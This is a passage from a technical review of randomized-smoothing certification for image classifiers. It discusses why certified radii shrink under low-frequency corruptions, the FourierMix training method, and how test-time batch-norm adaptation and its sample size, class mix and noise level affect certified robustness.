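Sun and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves represent gradual changes, such as the shift from a bright sky to a dark road, and high-frequency waves represent changes within a few pixels, such as the texture of gravel. A Fourier transform computes the amplitude (strength) and phase (position) of each wave. In photographs, low frequencies have much larger amplitudes than high ones.

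Gaussian noise, by contrast, has the same expected amplitude at every frequency. It is therefore weak relative to an image's coarse structure but overwhelms its fine detail. A network trained on noisy images learns to handle disturbances in the fine detail but gets little training on disturbances in the coarse structure.

They sorted the corruptions accordingly, by comparing the average spectra of corrupted images:

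| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| High frequency | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, pixelation, JPEG compression |
| Middle frequency | defocus blur, frosted glass, motion blur, zoom blur, elastic distortion |
| Low frequency | brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow |

In the low-frequency group, the ACR fell by up to 54% between clean images and the highest severity. But the corruptions also differ in strength and in kind, so this comparison does not isolate frequency. Sun and colleagues therefore added one wave pattern at a time to clean test images,

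$$\tilde x = x + r\,\epsilon\,U,$$

where $U$ is a wave of a single frequency with L2 size 1, $r$ is randomly 1 or −1, and $\epsilon = 4$. They certified 200 images for each frequency. The ACR was always below 0.3 for waves of low to middle frequency and much higher for waves of high frequency, with all three training methods they tried. Because every wave had the same size, frequency itself evidently matters.

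It is less clear that noise training is the cause. *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, the conference version, also tested interval bound propagation, a certification method that tracks the possible range of every value in the network and uses no random noise. At a radius of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 39.1% on clean images and 24.9% on the low-frequency corruptions, a relative loss of 36%. Smoothing with the same architecture, a ResNet-18, lost 34%, from 65.0% to 42.8%. The paper took this as a sign that the weakness is general, and the result also suggests that Gaussian noise cannot be the whole explanation.

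Brightness does not fit the pattern well. It belongs to the low-frequency group, but the ACR on brightened CIFAR-10 images was 0.439, only 5% below the clean value. Geometry probably explains part of the difference between brightness and contrast. Adding a constant to every pixel leaves the distances between images unchanged, apart from clipping, whereas reducing contrast by a factor $c$ shrinks them all by $c$. Suppose a classifier treats each low-contrast image exactly as it treats the original, and its prediction for the original first changes at a distance of 0.5. At half contrast, the prediction would change at 0.25. Even a classifier that ignored contrast would therefore have smaller radii on these images, and no adaptation method could restore the clean values.

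BN adaptation has the same limit. If it fully restores an image at half contrast, it also doubles the noise that smoothing added, so a network trained at $\sigma = 0.25$ effectively receives noise of $\sigma = 0.5$. Fog also lowers contrast, so the argument applies there to some extent.

### The adaptation test

Adaptation recovers much of the accuracy that ordinary networks lose on CIFAR-10-C, so it might also recover some of the lost certified radius. Sun and colleagues tested this in an appendix. For each corruption type, they drew 500 of the 10,000 test images at random, adapted the noise-trained ResNet-110 to them once with BN adaptation or TENT, then froze the network and computed its ACR.

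| Corruption | No adaptation | BN adaptation | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.441 | 0.442 |
| Shot noise | 0.448 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| Impulse noise | 0.421 | 0.417 | 0.419 |
| Defocus blur | 0.380 | 0.369 | 0.369 |
| Frosted glass | 0.346 | 0.338 | 0.337 |
| Motion blur | 0.338 | 0.326 | 0.328 |
| Zoom blur | 0.357 | 0.345 | 0.346 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.392 | 0.394 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.345 |
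| Fog | 0.187 | 0.181 | 0.182 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.330 |
| Pixelation | 0.420 | 0.411 | 0.412 |
| JPEG compression | 0.440 | 0.432 | 0.434 |
| Mean (mACR) | 0.363 | 0.356 | 0.357 |

Neither BN adaptation nor TENT raised the ACR on any corruption. Each lowered it on 14 types and left it unchanged on one, which was frost for BN adaptation and snow for TENT. The overall loss was under 2%. The blurs and elastic distortion had the largest losses, at about 3%, while the low-frequency group lost about 1%.

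Sun and colleagues think adaptation failed because 500 images were too few to correct the shift, and that the network may instead have become "biased towards the small subset of test data used for adaptation". Nandy and colleagues similarly note that BN adaptation typically requires a large set of test images from one distribution. But no run varied the size of the set, so the experiment cannot confirm this explanation, and 500 images were enough for Nado and colleagues when they measured predictions without certificates. A larger set would have been practical, since re-estimating the statistics from all 10,000 images would have taken about a tenth of the computation for one certificate. Certifying the result takes far longer. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, each column of the table represents about six and a half days on one graphics card.

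### How much the result establishes

Adaptation probably lowered the ACR slightly for this network, but the loss is small enough that chance needs to be considered. With 2,500 certified images per corruption type, sampling alone gives each ACR a standard error of up to about 0.01, and the largest change in the table is 0.012. Most of this error cancels out if Sun and colleagues certified the same images before and after adaptation. The consistent direction of the changes also makes chance a less likely explanation. If adaptation had no effect and the corruption types were independent, all 14 changes would go in the same direction about once in 8,000 experiments. The true odds are less extreme because the corruption types share a network and probably many of the original images. The two published measurements of the baseline, 0.363 and 0.343, differ by about three times the effect of adaptation,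 so a second training run could still give a different answer.

Sun and colleagues omit several details that could change the result, including whether they added Gaussian noise to the adaptation images. Certification runs the network only on noisy copies, so statistics from noise-free images would describe inputs that the frozen model never receives.

They also do not say which severities the 500 images came from. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 images at each of five severities, so "500 of 10,000" could mean a single severity, a mixture, or a separate set for each. If the images all came from the highest severity, the new statistics would be a poor fit for mild corruption, where adaptation tends to do harm anyway.

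They also do not report whether the adaptation images overlapped with the certified ones. If they drew the two sets independently, about 25 of every 500 certified images would also have been used for adaptation, too few to matter much. If the sets were identical, the network would have adapted to the same images it was scored on, which would normally favour adaptation and make the negative result more striking.

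The settings are also hard to reconstruct. For BN adaptation, they refer readers to a 2010 paper on domain adaptation, which predates batch normalisation by five years, so it is unclear whether they replaced the stored statistics or blended them with new ones, and with what weight. TENT probably made very few updates, since one pass over 500 images in batches of 200 gives only three. That would explain why the TENT and BN results never differ by more than 0.002.

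They also report only the ACR, so adaptation may have improved accuracy without anyone noticing. ACR and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, switching from plain noise training to SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial images, raised the mACR on CIFAR-10-C from 0.343 to 0.447 but lowered average accuracy from 64.4% to 63.7%. An operator who cares mainly about correct predictions in fog would want both figures for the adapted network.

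Finally, adaptation has less room to improve a noise-trained network. In the tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, BN adaptation helped an ordinary network most on the noise corruptions. The network of Sun and colleagues had already learned to handle noise. Its ACR under Gaussian noise was 0.448, close to the 0.461 on clean images, so there was almost nothing to recover in the category where adaptation usually helps most.

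Sun and colleagues describe adaptation as "ineffective" in combination with certified defences in the main text of *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, but they call the experiment preliminary in the appendix. The appendix's description fits the evidence better, because the experiment shows only that one unspecified way of adapting one network to 500 images did not enlarge its certified radii. In the 2021 preprint, they encouraged others to design adaptation methods that need less data, and in both versions they asked for more theory on certifying adaptive models. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* later provided such theory for a different kind of adaptation.

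### FourierMix, a training-time alternative

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose acts before deployment. FourierMix alters the training images so that the network meets disturbances at all frequencies. To make one altered image, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the amplitude and phase of every wave in the original image.
2. Multiply each amplitude by a random factor between $1-s_A$ and $1+s_A$, where $s_A$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
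3. Shift each phase by a random angle of at most $s_P$, which for CIFAR images lies between 15 and 45 degrees.
4. Turn the waves back into an image and average it, with random weights, with a geometrically transformed copy of the original (an affine transformation, such as a rotation or shear).
5. Repeat this several times, average the results, and mix in some of the original image.

Step 2 is the main difference from Gaussian noise. Suppose a coarse pattern has an amplitude of 100 and a fine one an amplitude of 1. Noise with an amplitude of about 1 at every frequency changes the coarse pattern by 1% and the fine one by 100%. FourierMix with $s_A = 0.4$ changes each by up to 40%. The phase shifts are limited because phase carries most of the information about what the image shows, and large random shifts would make the image unrecognisable.

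Sun and colleagues combined FourierMix with a training penalty for inconsistent predictions. For each training image, they made two FourierMix versions and added Gaussian noise twice to each of the three images, giving six inputs. Let $p_{ij}$ be the predicted probabilities for noisy copy $i$ of version $j$, $\bar p_j$ their average for that version, and $\bar p$ the average over all six. The penalty is

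$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_j\,\|\,\bar p) + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_{ij}\,\|\,\bar p_j)\Big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term penalises disagreement between the original image and its FourierMix versions, so that changes at any frequency have less effect on the prediction. The second term penalises disagreement between noisy copies of the same version, which directly helps certification. The CIFAR-10 experiments use $\lambda = 40$ and $\eta = 10$ and add the penalty to the usual classification loss.

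The ACR on CIFAR-10-C improved as follows:

| Training | Clean | All corruptions | Low frequency | Middle frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.435 |
| Noise and FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.326 | 0.386 | 0.453 |
| Noise and consistency between noisy copies | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.451 | 0.520 |
| Noise, FourierMix and the full penalty | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.473 | 0.521 |

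The complete method raised the mACR by 0.097, or 27%, whereas adaptation had lowered it by 0.006 or 0.007. Most of the gain, 0.076, came from consistency between noisy copies, an existing technique for clean images. FourierMix's frequency-based images and the full penalty added another 0.021, mostly where the frequency analysis would predict, improving the low-frequency group by 0.038 and the high-frequency group by 0.001. Under fog, the ACR rose from 0.187 to 0.235 with consistency and to 0.275 with the complete method, still only about half the ACR on clean images.

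The mACR also rose on ten other CIFAR-10 corruption types designed by different researchers, from 0.314 with noise training to 0.393 with consistency and 0.419 with the complete method. Sun and colleagues also built a benchmark of 192 test sets, each with synthetic disturbances centred on one frequency. On this benchmark, the complete method beat the same penalty with AugMix images by an average of 11.8%. The ten independent corruptions are probably the fairer test, because FourierMix and the benchmark both perturb images through their Fourier spectra, though with different formulas.

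FourierMix made little difference on ImageNet-C. Enforcing consistency between noisy copies raised the mACR from 0.256 to 0.395, and the complete method reached 0.397. The ACR under fog was still only 0.039.

FourierMix and adaptation also suit different situations. FourierMix requires the original training data and a new training run, and the developer has to anticipate the disturbances in a general way. An operator who receives a finished model and then encounters fog can neither retrain it nor prepare for the fog in advance. In principle, that operator could adapt a network trained with FourierMix, but Sun and colleagues adapted only the plain noise-trained network.

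### Later results

Nobody seems to have published a repeat or extension of the adaptation test since, but other researchers have continued to improve training. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* introduced CAT-RS, which adjusts the training loss for each image according to how reliably the network classifies noisy copies of it. When the network classifies all the sampled copies correctly, CAT-RS searches for the noise that would mislead it most and trains on that. It uses a milder loss for harder images.

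CAT-RS reached an mACR of 0.475 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with a baseline of 0.343, though noise was the only alteration to its training images. Its ACR was 0.293 under fog and 0.228 under low contrast, about the same as with FourierMix. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups differed and each corruption type had only 500 test images. Still, it suggests that a network can gain robustness to low-frequency corruptions without training on low-frequency disturbances.

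*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, networks trained on noisy images from one domain also tolerated noise on images from an unseen domain, and their certified robustness carried over. Training that strengthens this tolerance may therefore also help on corrupted images.

Another option is to replace the BN layers. *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) found that, when smoothed classifiers were pre-trained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another, BN considerably weakened the transfer of robustness because its statistics differed between the two datasets. Layers that normalise each image by its own statistics avoided this mismatch. They also satisfy the smoothing theorem without a freezing step, since the output for each noisy copy depends only on that copy. The transfer experiments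 did not test whether such networks keep larger certified radii than BN networks in fog or at low contrast.

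## Choosing the adaptation images: size, class mix and bias

In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun and colleagues blame the 500 adaptation images for the failure to enlarge certified radii. A small set could bias a network because the estimated BN means and variances may be off by chance, the class mix may differ from that of the training data, or gradient updates may fit the particular images instead of the corruption. Collecting more images reduces only the chance errors.

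### How many images the statistics need

If a channel's values have a standard deviation of $s$, the mean estimated from $n$ independent images has a standard error of about $s/\sqrt{n}$. The standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about $s/\sqrt{2n}$ if the values are normally distributed. The table gives both standard errors in units of $s$, along with the average number of CIFAR-10 classes missing from a random set of $n$ images.

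| Images | Error of the mean | Error of the standard deviation | Classes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 4.3 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0 |

These figures are based on a single value per image. A BN layer also averages over the positions within an image, so the real errors are usually smaller, especially in early layers, where each channel has many positions.

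Replacing a stored mean helps when the mean has shifted by more than the error in the new estimate. The shift has to exceed 0.18 standard deviations with 32 images but only 0.045 with 500, so 500 independent images are enough to correct even small shifts.

Experiments on ordinary networks gave similar results. Benz and colleagues varied the number of images used to adapt a ResNet-18 to Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C. Two images gave better accuracy than no adaptation, eight raised it above 70%, and going beyond 32 made no significant difference. On ImageNet-C, when Schneider and colleagues discarded the training statistics, they needed about eight images to beat the unadapted ResNet-50 and got most of the remaining gain by 32 to 64 images.

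Smaller or less regular shifts require more images. Adaptation began to help after about 32 images on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R and after about 64 on ObjectNet. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, where there is no shift to correct, adaptation with small batches lowered accuracy, and the drop shrank as batches grew.

All of this assumes independent images, and consecutive frames from a camera are far from independent. If the correlation between a channel's values in two frames is $r$ for neighbouring frames, $r^2$ for frames two apart, and so on, then $n$ frames are worth about

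$$n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent images. With $r = 0.9$, 500 frames are worth 26 images, and with $r = 0.99$ they are worth two or three. A roadside camera that records 25 frames a second collects 500 frames in 20 seconds, during which the same few vehicles may fill the picture.

### What a wrong class mix does

Suppose a channel helps to tell cars from trucks. Its values average +1 for cars and −1 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The training data contained equal numbers of both, and the next layer separates the classes at a normalised value of zero. If an operator re-estimates the statistics from a set with a different mix, the two classes move, even without any corruption:

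| Cars in the adaptation set | Mean | Standard deviation | Average car after normalisation | Average truck after normalisation | Cars on the wrong side of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.12 | 0.89 | −0.89 | 2% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.42 | −1.70 | 21% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −4 | 50% |

An 80/20 class mix gives an error of 0.6 in the mean, whether the set contains 50 images or 50,000. If the set contains only cars, normalisation removes the information that identified them as cars.

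The adaptation set should therefore match the class mix of the training data, which may differ from the mix in the incoming images. If 80% of the incoming images are cars, a model using statistics from a representative sample of those images would still misclassify a fifth of the cars, because its later layers were trained on a balanced mix.

Benz and colleagues offer some evidence that the content of the adaptation images matters little. In a randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50, different batches of clean images had very similar statistics, while clean and noisy batches differed much more. But these batches were drawn at random from a dataset with a thousand classes, so each held a broad mix of classes. Nandy and colleagues prefer adaptation images from several classes.

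### Streams that arrive in class order

Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured how much damage an uneven class mix does. They ordered CIFAR-10-C images at the highest severity so that images of the same class tended to arrive together, and used each method to adapt a ResNet-18 online in batches of 64. For comparison, they ran the same methods on the same images in random order.

| Method | Accuracy, class-ordered | Accuracy, shuffled |
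|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| BN adaptation | 26.6% | 78.4% |
| TENT | 23.6% | 81.2% |
| LAME | 63.8% | 55.9% |
| Balanced memory with ordinary BN | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| NOTE | 78.9% | 79.9% |

BN adaptation gained 21 points on shuffled images but lost 31 on images sorted by class. TENT lost only three points more on the sorted images, so the batch statistics caused nearly all of the damage in this case. Class order can also do harm through the entropy updates alone. In the 2023 tests of SAR, a vision transformer collapsed on class-sorted snow and frost images even though it had no batch statistics to distort.

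Larger batches reduced the damage because they were more likely to contain a fair mix of classes. On ImageNet-C sorted by class, where a batch of 64 images covers only two or three of the thousand classes, BN adaptation lowered accuracy from 13.9% to 3.1%.

Gong and colleagues found the same problem in recorded data. On KITTI driving images with rain added by other researchers, accuracy fell from 87.7% without adaptation to 64.6% with BN adaptation and 60.4% with TENT. NOTE avoided these drops of more than 20 points and reached 89.1%, but its small gain over the unadapted network may be chance, because results varied by two to four points between runs.

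NOTE combines two remedies. One is a memory of 64 images that keeps the adaptation set balanced:

1. The network classifies each new image.
2. If the memory has room, the image goes in.
3. If the memory is full and the predicted class is not the largest class in it, the new image replaces a random image from the largest class.
4. If the predicted class is the largest, the new image replaces a random image of the same class with probability $m/k$, where $m$ is the number of images of that class in the memory and $k$ the number seen so far.

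Step 4 gives early and late images of a class a similar chance of being in the memory. After every 64 images, NOTE updates the batch-normalization statistics from the memory and takes one gradient step to reduce prediction entropy.

The other remedy is a modified BN layer that compares each image's own mean and variance with the stored values and corrects the stored values only if the difference is larger than chance would explain. Gong and colleagues used this layer from the start of training, so an operator with a finished BN network cannot simply add it. The memory works without it, as the row for ordinary BN shows. In *Diversity-aware Buffer for Coping with Temporally Correlated Data Streams*, Döbler, Marencke and colleagues (2024) likewise combine a class-balanced buffer with a loss that favours diverse, low-entropy predictions, and report stable adaptation on corruptions and natural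 shifts based on ImageNet.

This kind of memory balances predicted classes, which may be wrong. For example, if the network correctly classifies 80% of 400 car images and 80% of 100 truck images, it labels 340 images as cars, 20 of them wrongly, and 160 as trucks, 80 of them wrongly. Giving the two predicted groups equal weight still leaves about 72% cars, and the error in the channel mean only falls from 0.6 to 0.44. The real results were much better than this, perhaps because the predictions improved during adaptation.

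LAME avoids distorted statistics by leaving the network unchanged. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) introduced it after testing existing methods on a range of datasets, shifts and models, without using knowledge of the test conditions to choose their settings, and finding that across these scenarios they did worse than no adaptation. LAME adjusts the output probabilities for a batch so that images with similar features receive similar labels, while penalising departures from the original predictions. This helps when neighbouring images share a class. On shuffled images, it made Gong and colleagues' network nearly two points worse.

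ROID, another online method, estimates the class mix of each batch from its average predicted probabilities $\hat p$ and uses it to correct the predictions. According to *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), it first smooths the estimate for each of the $C$ classes,

$$\bar p = \frac{\hat p+\eta}{1+\eta C},$$

with a larger $\eta$ when the batch looks balanced, so that no class gains an advantage from small fluctuations.

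LAME and ROID are hard to combine with a smoothing certificate, because their prediction for one image depends on the others in its batch. A balanced memory can be used with a certificate if the operator fills the memory, adapts the network and then freezes the network. NOTE's modified BN layer also satisfies the theorem once its stored values are fixed, since its corrections then depend only on the current input.

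### What the entropy updates add

TENT makes one update per batch, so the size of the set also limits how far the parameters can move. On CIFAR, Wang and colleagues used batches of 128 and the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Sun and colleagues state that they followed the original settings, so one pass over 500 images would make four updates. Each early Adam update changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate, so four updates move a scale or shift by at most about 0.004. For comparison, the scales usually start training at 1.

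Repeated passes over a small set are riskier. A standard ResNet-110 has about 8,100 BN scales and shifts, enough to fit peculiarities of 500 images if training runs long enough. When Wang and colleagues used TENT to adapt a house-number classifier to handwritten digits, its error fell from 10.0% after one pass to 8.2% after ten. But they measured error on the same images they used for adaptation, so the result does not show that ten passes would help as much on new images.

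Guha Majumdar and Saha varied the batch size in their 2026 study. They used six CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severities 3 and 5, which makes 12 conditions, and averaged the accuracy over them:

| Batch size | Updates per 10,000 images | No adaptation | BN adaptation | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 313 | 68.5% | 82.3% | 83.8% | 82.3% |
| 128 | 79 | 68.5% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.4% |
| 512 | 20 | 68.5% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 83.8% |

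BN adaptation improved with every increase in batch size in all 12 conditions, though batches of 32 already gave about nine tenths of the gain from batches of 512. EATA also improved in all 12, but its settings probably excluded almost every image from the gradient updates, so its results are mostly further evidence about BN statistics.

TENT improved steadily with batch size in only 5 of the 12 conditions. In the other seven, accuracy peaked at a batch size of 128 and fell slightly at 512. On the most severe contrast corruption, it was 88.3% at the smallest batch size, 88.4% at 128 and 87.8% at 512. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates, and Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that TENT's accuracy reflects a trade-off between the two. They note that confirming this would require varying the number of updates separately from the batch size.

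The learning rate complicates the comparison further. Niu and colleagues rescale it with the batch size because a fixed rate often fails for entropy minimisation. For single images, they use 1/16 of their batch-64 rate with ResNets and 1/32 with vision transformers. An operator who changes the batch size without changing the learning rate may therefore mistake an effect of the optimiser for an effect of the images.

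### Why the certified radius did not rise

An ordinary network with TENT thus classifies about 88% of severely low-contrast images correctly, yet neither BN adaptation nor TENT raised the average certified radius (ACR) on low-contrast images in the test by Sun and colleagues. Their explanation has to account for both the lack of a gain and the small loss.

Chance errors in the new statistics could explain the loss. Where there is little shift to correct, imprecise statistics only reduce performance, as they seem to have done on the mildest brightness changes in the 2026 study. But chance errors do not explain the lack of a gain very well, since 32 images were enough for large gains in ordinary networks.

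The other two kinds of bias, class imbalance and overfitting, are even less likely causes. A random draw of 500 images from CIFAR-10-C contains about 50 of each class, give or take seven, so the classes were nearly balanced. BN adaptation makes no gradient updates but lost as much as TENT, so overfitting by the entropy updates cannot be the main problem.

Alternatively, the adaptation images may have lacked the smoothing noise; the published details don't rule this out. For example, a channel that responds to fine detail might have a standard deviation of 0.1 on blurred images. Smoothing noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in that channel would raise the total to 0.27. If the normalization layer had stored 0.1, its output on the noisy copies would have a standard deviation of 2.7 instead of 1. For a channel that responds to coarse brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the same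 noise would make the output's standard deviation only 8% too large.

The pattern of the losses fits this hypothesis, since they were about 3% for fog, low contrast and most blurs, which all weaken fine detail, and under 1% for brightness, snow and frost. The size of the losses fits less well, because errors like those in this example should cause much larger losses unless Sun and colleagues blended the new statistics with the old ones.

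Re-estimation itself may also harm a noise-trained network. In experiments by Nandy and colleagues, such networks lost certified radius on CIFAR-10 even though the adaptation images contained noise, although an ImageNet network gained. Re-estimation may do this harm by amplifying the noise. Suppose the detail channel has a standard deviation of 0.32 on sharp noisy images and 0.27 on blurred noisy ones. New statistics would scale up everything in the channel by 19%, including the noise. This explanation predicts small losses on the same corruptions as the missing-noise hypothesis, so the published pattern is consistent with both.

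These explanations remain hypotheses. A small experiment could distinguish between them by adapting the same network with 500 and with 9,500 images, with and without smoothing noise, and certifying the same 500 held-out images each time. Repeating the 500-image runs with several random adaptation sets would show how much the results depend on which images are chosen.

| Change | If 500 images were too few | If the images lacked noise | If re-estimation itself does harm |
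|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 images instead of 500 | ACR rises | Little change | Little change |
| Noise added to the adaptation images | Little change | ACR rises | Loss remains |
| Ten different sets of 500 | ACR varies between sets | Similar loss each time | Similar loss each time |

Testing the first two changes in all four combinations, on contrast and motion blur at one severity, requires eight certification runs. At the 2019 speed of 15 seconds per image, these would take about 17 hours on one graphics card. The experiment needs all the combinations because there may be more than one cause.

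### Collecting an adaptation set in practice

For BN adaptation, a few hundred independent images are a sensible target, since mild shifts need more precise statistics than severe corruption does. Spacing matters more than the number of images. A camera that saves one frame every ten seconds takes 83 minutes to collect 500, but they are far more varied than 500 frames from 20 seconds of video. If the interval is too long, though, the fog may lift before the set is complete.

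The class mix should be close to that of the training data. An operator can approximate this by selecting images by predicted class, in equal numbers if the training data were balanced, and checking a small sample of the predictions by eye. Instead of discarding images, the operator can weight them. With 400 cars and 100 trucks, counting each truck four times restores the balanced mean, but the 500 images are then only as informative as 320 equally weighted ones. If some classes hardly appear at all, blending the new statistics with the training values limits the resulting error.

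Before using the adapted network, the operator should compare it with the original on recent images that are used in neither adaptation nor the later certification. Labeling a few of these images is very useful, because a network can be wrong even when its confidence or its majorities under noise have increased. Suppose the operator labels 200 images, and on 20 of them one network is right and the other is wrong. If the adapted network is right on 15 of those 20, that is moderately good evidence of improvement, since a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time if the networks were equally accurate. For certified use, the operator should compare the networks on noisy copies of the images. A thousand copies per image give a rough estimate of the majorities and take a hundredth of the computation of a full certificate.

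Repeating the adaptation with different sets shows how much the result depends on which images are used. With 5,000 suitable images, an operator could adapt ten copies of the network to 500 images each and test them all on the same held-out images. If their accuracy varies by more than the average gain over the original network, 500 images are too few for this shift, and the remedy is to adapt a single network to all 5,000. If the operator instead picks the best of the ten, its held-out score will be somewhat too high because it was selected partly by chance, so a fair estimate requires fresh images.

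## Adapting to the smoothing noise

Certification by smoothing causes a distribution shift that is known in advance, because the base classifier runs only on noisy copies of an image and the operator chooses the noise level $\sigma$. By contrast, an operator can adapt a network to fog only once there are foggy images to collect. On a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph, noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ moves each copy an L2 distance of about 194 from the original. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 75.2% of clean ImageNet images correctly but only 0.3% at that noise level, so smoothing it directly yields almost no certificates.

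The usual remedy is to train the base classifier on noisy images. Nandy and colleagues wanted to certify adversarially trained networks instead because they withstand known attacks better than noise-trained ones, but these networks also fail under heavy noise. Their method, Certification through Adaptation, uses BN adaptation to prepare a trained network for the noise without retraining it.

### Certification through Adaptation

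The method has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a varied set of clean images.
2. Add Gaussian noise of that level to each image.
3. Replace the BN statistics in a copy of the network completely with those of the noisy images, then freeze the copy.
4. Certify the test image with this copy as the base classifier, using the same $\sigma$.

Because the method corrects only for noise, the clean images can come from the training data, in any number and with a balanced class mix. On CIFAR-10, adapting with training images gave almost the same certified accuracy as adapting with test images. For an ImageNet network adapted at $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy under noise rose from 9.1% with 8 images to 37.6% with 32, 45.4% with 128 and 47.2% with 512.

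The roadside operator would lose this convenience in fog, because the adaptation images would need both fog and smoothing noise. Nandy and colleagues certified only uncorrupted test images, so their results do not show how well the method works when another shift, such as fog, is combined with the noise.

The table below gives accuracy under Gaussian noise before and after adaptation. The adversarial training allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3 on ImageNet and up to 1 on CIFAR-10.

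| Network | $\sigma = 0.25$, before | After | $\sigma = 0.5$, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 11.8% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 9.8% | 53.7% | 0.9% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 10.9% | 40.1% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 47.5% | 75.8% | 21.5% | 64.9% |

On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$, both networks are nearly useless without adaptation, and only the adversarially trained one recovers with it. The geometry of Gaussian noise suggests why. A noise vector of length 194 is spread over about 150,000 colour values, and its component along any single direction has a standard deviation of only 0.5. A network that withstands a perturbation of length 3 in the most harmful direction should therefore tolerate most of this noise, as long as its layers receive values in the range they were trained on. Noise widens the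 spread of values in many channels, which makes the stored statistics wrong, and BN adaptation corrects them. A standard network can fail after a much smaller perturbation in a harmful direction, so correcting its statistics is not enough.

This explanation is informal, but two observations support it. Nandy and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the loss of an adversarially trained network. Under heavy noise, the unadapted network gave large weight to the background, while the adapted one again responded mainly to the object. Certified robustness also grew with the size of the perturbations used in training. On CIFAR-10 at a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5, adapted networks had an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.386 for a training perturbation of 0.5, 0.582 for 1, 0.687 for 1.5 and 0.726 for 2.5. The ACR levelled off at a perturbation of 3, where it was 0.721.

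### Choosing a noise level for each image

Images far from the boundary between two classes tolerate more noise than images close to it, and more noise allows a larger certified radius. Nandy and colleagues therefore added a second technique, Auto-Noise, which chooses among eight values of $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 1.0. For each test image, it runs a short certification with 1,000 noisy copies at every level, picks the level with the largest estimated radius, and repeats the certification at that level with 100,000 new copies. The search adds only 8,000 runs of the network. Adapted networks use separate BN statistics for each noise level.

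The next table shows the ACR on clean test images. The noise-trained and SmoothAdv networks were trained at $\sigma = 0.5$, and the adversarially trained ones with perturbations up to size 3. Dashes mark combinations with no comparable figure.

| Network | One $\sigma$, original | One $\sigma$, adapted | Auto-Noise, original | Auto-Noise, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 0.494 | – | 0.821 | 0.695 |
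| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.733 | – | 0.965 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.367 | 0.721 | 0.702 | 1.102 |
| ImageNet, noise-trained | 0.811 | – | 0.880 | 1.095 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | – | 0.711 | 0.261 | 1.148 |

At a single noise level, adaptation roughly doubled the ACR of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. With Auto-Noise, adaptation raised that network's ACR from 0.702 to 1.102 but lowered the noise-trained network's ACR from 0.821 to 0.695. The noise-trained network's stored statistics already fit the noise at $\sigma = 0.5$, so adaptation has little to correct there. They do not fit at the other levels, so one would expect adaptation to help, as it did on ImageNet.

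Part of the loss on CIFAR-10 may be an artefact of how certified accuracy is measured. An unadapted network may assign nearly every image to one class when the noise is much stronger than in training. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to that class, and each of them counts as correct with a large radius. One adversarially trained network seems to show this pattern, since its certified accuracy without adaptation stayed between 9% and 11% at every radius from 1.25 to 2.25. Adaptation cut the noise-trained network's certified accuracy at radius 2 from 7.0% to 1.7%, and the loss of such an artefact could explain this drop. On ImageNet, a single class makes up 0.1% of the images, so the same behaviour would add almost nothing to certified accuracy. Breaking down the certificates by class would test this explanation.

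### Where the guarantee holds and where it fails

If the method uses one $\sigma$ and stores one copy of the adapted network, that network is an ordinary frozen model and its certificates are valid. But the published procedure adapts separately for each test image. If it draws new adaptation images or noise each time, an image and its perturbed version go through slightly different networks even at the same $\sigma$.

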